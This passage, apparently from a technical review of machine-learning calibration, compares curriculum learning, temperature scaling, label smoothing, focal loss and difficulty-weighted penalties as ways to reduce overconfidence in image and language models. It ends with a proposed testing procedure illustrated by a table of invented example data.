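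To check this, they altered the test images. Removing fine detail lowered the easy-first network's score by 0.104, compared with 0.086 for the standard network. Adding fine-grained noise lowered it by 0.201, compared with 0.177. Suppressing coarse structure lowered the easy-first network's score by less than the standard network's (0.249 compared with 0.276). Easy-first training made the network rely more on texture. The first phase of PaceShift alone had the opposite effect, even though it also begins its selection with a favoured subset, so the choice of difficulty score matters.

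A shortcut of this kind could plausibly harm calibration on hard images. If an animal's texture matches its surroundings, a network that relies on texture may label the animal as background with high confidence. He and colleagues did not report ECE for the easy-first network, so this is a guess.

### What rewarding confidence did

The study's best evidence on the difference between confidence and calibration comes from a control that rewarded confidence directly. During the second phase, He and colleagues added a loss term that pushes every pixel's probability towards 0 or 1. The resulting network segmented well, scoring 0.886 against 0.878 for standard training. But its ECE was worse, at 0.024 against 0.019, and its average confidence on wrong pixels reached 0.94.

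A milder version had a similar drawback. Choosing the preferred output in the second phase by confidence alone gave slightly better segmentation than choosing at random, but worse calibration (an ECE of 0.015 compared with 0.013). These controls are single runs, though the gap between 0.024 and 0.011 is far larger than the variation He and colleagues saw between runs.

Raising a network's confidence can therefore make it less well calibrated even as it becomes more accurate. The APW analysis suggests that easy-first weighting raises confidence on easy examples, though a curriculum may not have the same effect as a reward for confidence.

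### Training order in language models

Researchers have tested the order of training examples more systematically in language models than in image segmentation, but they mostly measure accuracy. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measured confidence. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with four to eight billion parameters on the same 20,000 mathematics problems, changing only the order. They ranked the problems by ten measures, including the number of reasoning steps and the model's own uncertainty, and tried each ranking in both directions. They compared each order with a random one on 512 problems from each of five benchmarks.

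Neither easy-first nor hard-first training consistently gave higher accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma3-4B got 25.8% right when the problems with the fewest steps came first, 21.7% after a random order and 19.5% when the problems with the most steps came first. The pattern was reversed for Llama3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it got 60.4% right with the fewest steps first, 62.5% in random order and 70.9% with the most steps first. With 512 problems, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of up to three percentage points. Many of the roughly 300 results could therefore differ from the baseline by chance, although a ten-point difference between two orders is probably real for those two training runs.

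To measure confidence, Jia and colleagues gave Llama 200 problems from each benchmark. One of their measures is the logit gap, the average difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). If the model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the gap is log(0.90/0.05) = 2.9. The model had larger gaps on the benchmarks after training on the problems with the largest gaps first than after training on those with the smallest gaps first. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. Training on the low-perplexity problems first led to lower perplexity afterwards.

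Whether problems were ranked by perplexity or by logit gap, starting with those on which the model was already confident made it more confident on other problems. Jia and colleagues call any ranking in ascending order "forward", which puts the easy problems first for perplexity but the hard ones first for the logit gap. Their summary, that forward curricula produce more cautious models, therefore fits the logit gap but not perplexity. They also report the opposite pattern for entropy summed over the whole answer, which depends on the answer's length as well as the model's certainty.

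The logit gap and perplexity results come closest here to directly supporting the first half of the APW argument, that an easy-first order raises confidence on new examples. They don't show better calibration. A large logit gap may only mean that the model gives a high probability to a comma as the next token, and none of these measures is the probability that the final answer is right.

Accuracy did not consistently move with confidence either. When Llama trained on the largest gaps first instead of the smallest, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 38.5% on MathBench, another set of mathematics problems, but fell from 69.9% to 66.8% on GSM8K. Both changes are about one standard error. If the fall on GSM8K is real, the model became more confident and less accurate there, which makes any overconfidence worse.

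### Order and task success

Other recent studies disagree on whether order matters for language models. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* used artificial problems whose difficulty depends on their structure, such as the number of inference steps. It compared random sampling with several easy-first, hard-first and mixed schedules, using the same number of updates for each. The models trained on problems with up to five steps and were then tested on problems with up to 18. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest Llama model after reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is rewarded for correct ones.

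| Inference steps | Random order | Easy first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 11 or more | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The two orders produced nearly the same accuracy at every level of difficulty, and answers of similar length. *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, by contrast, found that an easy-to-hard path beat the same path in reverse on the hardest problems in 92 of 99 conditions. The two studies used different tasks and schedules, and neither result is about confidence.

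A curriculum that gets harder gradually can also become too hard. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a model on GSM8K using reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. Comparing answers doesn't help when the model always gets a problem right or always gets it wrong, so they repeatedly estimated each problem's difficulty during training from the share of the model's answers that were correct.

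The model reached a test accuracy of 0.645 when trained on problems of medium difficulty throughout. Moving up in stages to moderately hard problems raised this to 0.659, and going on to still harder ones lowered it to 0.641. These are averages over three seeds, and the 0.659 result varied most between seeds.

The reward in this kind of training may affect calibration more than the order of the questions does. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the rest. If it gives A with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. A reward for correct answers alone therefore pushes the model to answer A every time, whereas cross-entropy would push it to give A a probability of 0.7. Reordering the questions does not remove that pressure.

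### Confidence by difficulty in finished models

Michael and colleagues found the hard-easy effect in language models. Measurements on finished models don't show whether a curriculum would correct this effect or whether training on too much easy material caused it, because the models differ in size, data and training method, and nobody varied the order of their training data while holding the rest fixed. Michael and colleagues' explanation of the effect doesn't involve training order.

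A model's stated confidence, such as "I am 80% sure", is text it has learned to produce, and it may not match the probability the model assigns to its answer. A curriculum could change one without changing the other, so an experiment on training order would have to record both.

The problems in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* would suit such an experiment. Their difficulty doesn't depend on any model's answers, so grouping by difficulty creates no bias. Because the two training orders produced almost the same accuracy at each level, any difference in the average gap between confidence and accuracy would come almost entirely from confidence. Suppose both models get 28% of the hardest problems right, but one has an average confidence of 0.60 and the other 0.50. Their overconfidence would be 0.32 and 0.22, and the difference of 0.10 would be due to training order, provided it appeared consistently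 across several seeds.

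## Cheaper ways to calibrate and what a curriculum could add

A curriculum takes at least one new training run, and usually more to score difficulty and choose the pace. Temperature scaling needs only a trained network and some labelled held-out data, and in He and colleagues' study of camouflaged objects it reached a slightly lower ECE than PaceShift. A curriculum is worth the extra training only if it calibrates better than temperature scaling, or if combining the two works better than temperature scaling alone.

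### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides all of a finished network's logits by one number, the temperature T:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Finding T takes four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then leave its weights alone.
2. Run it on held-out examples and store the logits.
3. For each candidate T, divide the logits by T, apply the softmax and compute the average cross-entropy.
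4. Keep the T with the lowest cross-entropy and use it for every later prediction.

The examples used to fit T can't also serve to measure the final calibration error.

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) explains that for two classes, the softmax reduces to σ(d/T), where d is the difference between the two logits and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If d = 3, the confidence is 0.95 at T = 1. Raising T to 1.5 reduces d/T to 2 and the confidence to 0.88. If 100 held-out predictions all have d = 3 and 88 of them are right, fitting T to them gives about 1.5.

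Temperature scaling lowers all confidences when the temperature is above 1 and raises them when it is below 1. Accuracy doesn't change, because the largest logit stays the largest. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the method a strong baseline that needs almost no extra computation.

As Rabanser and Papernot's results suggested, scaling hardly changes the ranking of predictions. In all 24 training runs in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), the rank correlation between the confidences before and after scaling was above 0.97.

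### What one temperature cannot fix

Suppose a two-class network gives every prediction a confidence of 0.86 and is right on 95% of easy cases and 77% of hard ones. If there are equally many of each, overall accuracy is 86%, so the best temperature is 1 and temperature scaling changes nothing. The network remains underconfident by 0.09 on easy cases and overconfident by 0.09 on hard ones. No other temperature could correct both errors, because predictions with the same confidence before scaling also have the same confidence after it.

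Using a temperature of 0.62 for the easy cases and 1.50 for the hard ones would solve the problem. But this requires a way to measure the difficulty of new cases without their labels. If no such measure exists, only a change to the network can separate the two groups, and a curriculum could provide that change.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can assign different confidences to predictions that started with the same confidence, though the difference isn't always in the right direction. Take two ten-class predictions with confidence 0.8. In the first, one rival class has nearly all of the remaining 0.2. In the second, nine rivals share it equally, so the top logit has a much larger lead. At T = 1.5, the first confidence drops to 0.72 and the second to 0.55. But ViT-B/16 was underconfident on the predictions with a large lead, so lowering their confidence more than the others'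 would worsen its calibration.

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* proposes learning a temperature for each prediction from the size of the lead, using as few as 50 held-out examples. Treating easy and hard cases differently in this way takes much less work than a curriculum. It doesn't help with the two-class example, because with two classes the lead and the confidence carry the same information.

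Wrong labels are another limit. Penso found that calibration methods are more sensitive to them than training is. If a two-class network is right on 95% of cases but 10% of the held-out labels are flipped, it appears to be right on only 86%, and the fitted temperature makes it underconfident by about 0.09. Curricula have looked best on noisy data, so a comparison on such data needs clean held-out labels for both methods.

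Ambiguous cases cause the opposite error. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full spread of human votes. The second was 1.26 to 3.48 times the first across all nine configurations. Using single labels raised the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10 images, but by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentence pairs. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) proved that, for networks that minimise the ordinary training loss, temperature scaling does worse as classes overlap more, and becomes no better than random with very many classes. Training with a form of mixup avoided this, so at least some problems call for a change in training.

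A temperature fitted at one hospital may be wrong at another. Roschewitz and colleagues found a partial fix for single models, which was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out set, about one for every ten real examples. This improved calibration on shifted data, though sometimes with the usual trade-off of worse calibration on ordinary data.

### Label smoothing

Several training methods change how strongly the network fits easy and hard examples without changing the order in which it sees them. Label smoothing is the simplest, and ignores difficulty altogether. It replaces the target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others with

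target_k = (1 − ε) · y_k + ε/K,

where y_k is the original target. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The loss now has a minimum at a finite margin, log(0.91/0.01) = 4.5, so the logits have no reason to keep growing.

The best confidence drops most for the easiest examples. If all the labels in a group of similar images agree, it drops from 1 to 0.91. If only 70% agree, it drops from 0.70 to 0.64. A network that is overconfident mainly on hard examples needs the larger drop on those instead.

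Peng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Perception and Semantic Aware Regularization for Sequential Confidence Calibration*, tried the reverse on networks that read text in photographs or transcribe speech. They observed that overconfidence grew with the share of hard examples, and that equal smoothing could leave some predictions underconfident and others still overconfident. Their smoothing strength is proportional to

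f(p) = 0.01 + 0.99 · (1 − p)²,

where p is the probability of the correct text. It is 0.02 at p = 0.9 and 0.64 at p = 0.2. Ao and colleagues' schemes did the opposite whenever γ was positive, smoothing confident examples more.

### Focal loss and its inverse

Focal loss began as a method for object detection, and *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* proposed it for calibration in 2020. It multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network gets more confident in the true class:

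focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, designed an inverse version, which gives more weight to easy examples:

inverse focal loss = −(1 + p)^γ · log p

The gradients of focal loss don't seem to fit its usual description as a loss that stresses hard examples. The table shows how strongly one example pushes up the logit of its true class, measured as minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit.

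| Loss | Easy example, p = 0.9 | Hard example, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.70 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1, ten classes | 0.010 | 0.61 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.003 | 0.70 |
| Inverse focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.325 | 0.53 |

On the hard example, focal loss and cross-entropy give the same gradient to two decimals, but on the easy one focal loss's gradient is about 34 times smaller. Focal loss emphasizes hard examples only by reducing the gradient from easy ones, which keep inflating the logits late in training.

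In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) explain the effect on calibration more formally. Focal loss isn't proper, meaning that predicting the true probability doesn't always minimize the expected loss. If 80% of a group of identical examples are positive, cross-entropy is lowest at a prediction of 0.80, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.63. They prove that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied after a fixed transformation that raises confidence. Without that transformation, the network's confidence is too low for the training data. Accuracy is lower on new data than on training data, so the network's lower confidence can roughly match its accuracy on new data.

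For two classes, the transformation is almost the same as temperature scaling with 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85. Training with γ = 2 therefore resembles ordinary training followed by dividing the logits by about 2.75. Because γ is chosen before anyone knows how overconfident the network would have become, this correction can be too large. According to *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025), a later variant, dual focal loss, was a response to the underconfidence that focal loss causes. Combining methods can also overcorrect. In *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning* (2022), mixup and focal loss each reduced overconfidence on CIFAR-10, but together they made the network underconfident.

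This evidence casts doubt on the idea that emphasizing easy examples improves calibration. If taking weight off easy examples lowers confidence, adding weight should raise it. This happened with Wang and colleagues' inverse focal loss, which, without later scaling, had a higher ECE than both cross-entropy and focal loss in most cases. A curriculum, however, adds weight to easy examples only temporarily. If APW did reduce overconfidence, its late emphasis on hard examples, which resembles focal loss, would be at least as likely a cause as its easy start.

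### A penalty that depends on difficulty

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, used difficulty more directly. Their loss rewards uncertain predictions, and more so on hard examples:

loss = −log p − α · s · H

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The difficulty weight s lies between 0 and 1, and α sets the overall strength. To calculate s, they passed each training image through CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images. An image counts as easy if its features are typical of its own class and unlike those of the average image. The score stays fixed throughout training.

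If the network spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, this loss is lowest where p × margin = 1/(α · s). With ten classes and α = 0.3, the best margin for an example with s = 0.9 is 4.2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. For s = 0.05 the best margin is about 67, so the penalty hardly restrains easy examples. Restraining hard examples more would help a network that is overconfident mainly on hard cases, provided the lower confidence carries over to hard cases it hasn't seen.

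| ResNet-34, test ECE | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Equal entropy penalty | Penalty scaled by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.073 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| ImageNet | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.016 |

Accuracy also rose on all three datasets, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points over cross-entropy. The ranking of correct predictions above wrong ones improved less, with the AUC on ImageNet rising from 0.860 to 0.865. The equal penalty was very sensitive to its strength because it made the network underconfident on the many easy images, and its ECE was 0.333 at α = 0.3. The scaled penalty kept ECE below 0.02 at every strength from 0.05 to 0.3, though a given α is a weaker penalty when s is below 1.

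These results compare losses before temperature scaling, so they don't show that the penalty beats temperature scaling. They do suggest an alternative to a curriculum. Anyone who has already scored difficulty can use the scores to set a penalty instead of an order, and has good reason to test both.

### Does a less overconfident start help?

Wang and colleagues found that networks that were less overconfident before temperature scaling ended up worse calibrated after it. They trained networks on house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR images and newsgroup posts, and measured ECE before and after scaling.

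| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.0303 → 0.0072 | 0.0184 → 0.0135 | 0.0101 → 0.0080 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0643 → 0.0095 | 0.0272 → 0.0254 | 0.0300 → 0.0139 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1953 → 0.0135 | 0.0227 → 0.0137 | 0.0234 → 0.0214 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.2082 → 0.0311 | 0.0585 → 0.0522 | 0.0382 → 0.0377 |

Before temperature scaling, cross-entropy was the worst calibrated on every dataset. After scaling it was the best of the three, though only barely on CIFAR-100. A fourth method, which penalizes large logits, beat it on the newsgroups. The proposed explanation is that the other losses push the logits closer together. After ordinary training, images that the network learned early tended to have larger logits than those it learned late, and label smoothing largely erased this difference. Temperature scaling can't restore a difference between easy and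 hard examples that training has removed, though it can shrink one that remains.

Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its test ECE before scaling, and a different strength might have done better after scaling. Komisarenko and Kull got quite different results for focal loss. On CIFAR-100, ECE after scaling was 0.030 with cross-entropy and 0.013 with focal loss at γ = 3. On CIFAR-10, focal loss at the same setting did worse than cross-entropy (0.015 against 0.010).

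In newer work, label smoothing looks worse than focal loss. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, compared eight training methods. After scaling, label smoothing had a higher log loss than cross-entropy in all five of their image settings. Focal loss had a lower log loss than cross-entropy in four of the five, but three of those differences were very small. Roschewitz and colleagues found that once they calibrated after training, no special loss consistently beat cross-entropy.

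So most of the gain from these losses is a change of scale that a single temperature can supply. On the CIFAR datasets, temperature scaling shrank the spread in ECE between Horowitz and Gal's eight methods from 2.2–6.3 percentage points to 0.5–1.1. Their own method, which trains a network to give similar predictions for similar images, kept an advantage after scaling. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, its log loss was 0.794, against 0.849 for cross-entropy, and it was better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones in all five image settings. Training can therefore add something that a temperature cannot, but a curriculum would also have to keep an advantage after scaling.

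Inverse focal loss is the closest of these methods to permanent easy-first weighting. After scaling, it beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though it was more overconfident before scaling. It did not beat cross-entropy on SVHN. An easy-first curriculum might likewise look harmful before scaling but turn out to be useful afterward, so unscaled ECE alone is not enough to judge it.

### The order of trial

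The first step is to fit a temperature to the standard network and measure its calibration on easy and hard test examples. If the remaining gaps are no larger than chance would produce, there is no reason to build a curriculum for calibration.

The second step is to train the curriculum network and its controls and fit a separate temperature to each, because a shared temperature would favour the network it was fitted to. The fitting criterion has to be the same for all, since Komisarenko and Kull lowered ECE by about a fifth on average just by choosing the temperature to minimise ECE instead of log loss.

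The invented results from the four-arm test show what this step can reveal. For simplicity, the example assumes that there are two classes and that all predictions within each difficulty group have the same confidence.

| Arm (invented data) | Best T | Easy: gap before → after | Hard: gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.55 | +0.025 → −0.023 | +0.150 → +0.054 |
| Random-order control | 1.39 | +0.020 → −0.019 | +0.120 → +0.050 |
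| Curriculum | 1.46 | +0.028 → −0.007 | +0.100 → +0.021 |
| Anti-curriculum | 1.34 | +0.015 → −0.028 | +0.125 → +0.062 |

Temperature scaling reduces the standard network's overconfidence on hard examples from 0.150 to 0.054, compared with 0.100 for the unscaled curriculum network. But it overcorrects the easy examples, because the hard ones need a temperature of about 2.0 and the easy ones only 1.3. The curriculum network's easy and hard examples need more similar temperatures, so a single temperature fits both better. Here the curriculum improves on temperature scaling alone, while the random-order control doesn't.

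Even so, a slightly more flexible adjustment could replace the curriculum. On the standard network, Platt scaling could change each logit difference d to 0.95d − 0.80, which would bring both gaps to zero. This works because the easy and hard examples already have different scores. The tester should try such an adjustment before crediting the curriculum.

The third step is to compare how well the networks rank correct predictions above wrong ones, for instance by each network's error rate on the 80% of cases where it is most confident. In the invented example, the standard and curriculum networks rank equally well because they have the same accuracy in each group and both put every easy case above every hard one. A curriculum would improve the ranking if it gave easy cases higher confidence than hard ones that had previously scored the same. It could also lower ECE while making the ranking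 worse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods for improving confidence estimates make it harder to detect misclassified examples.
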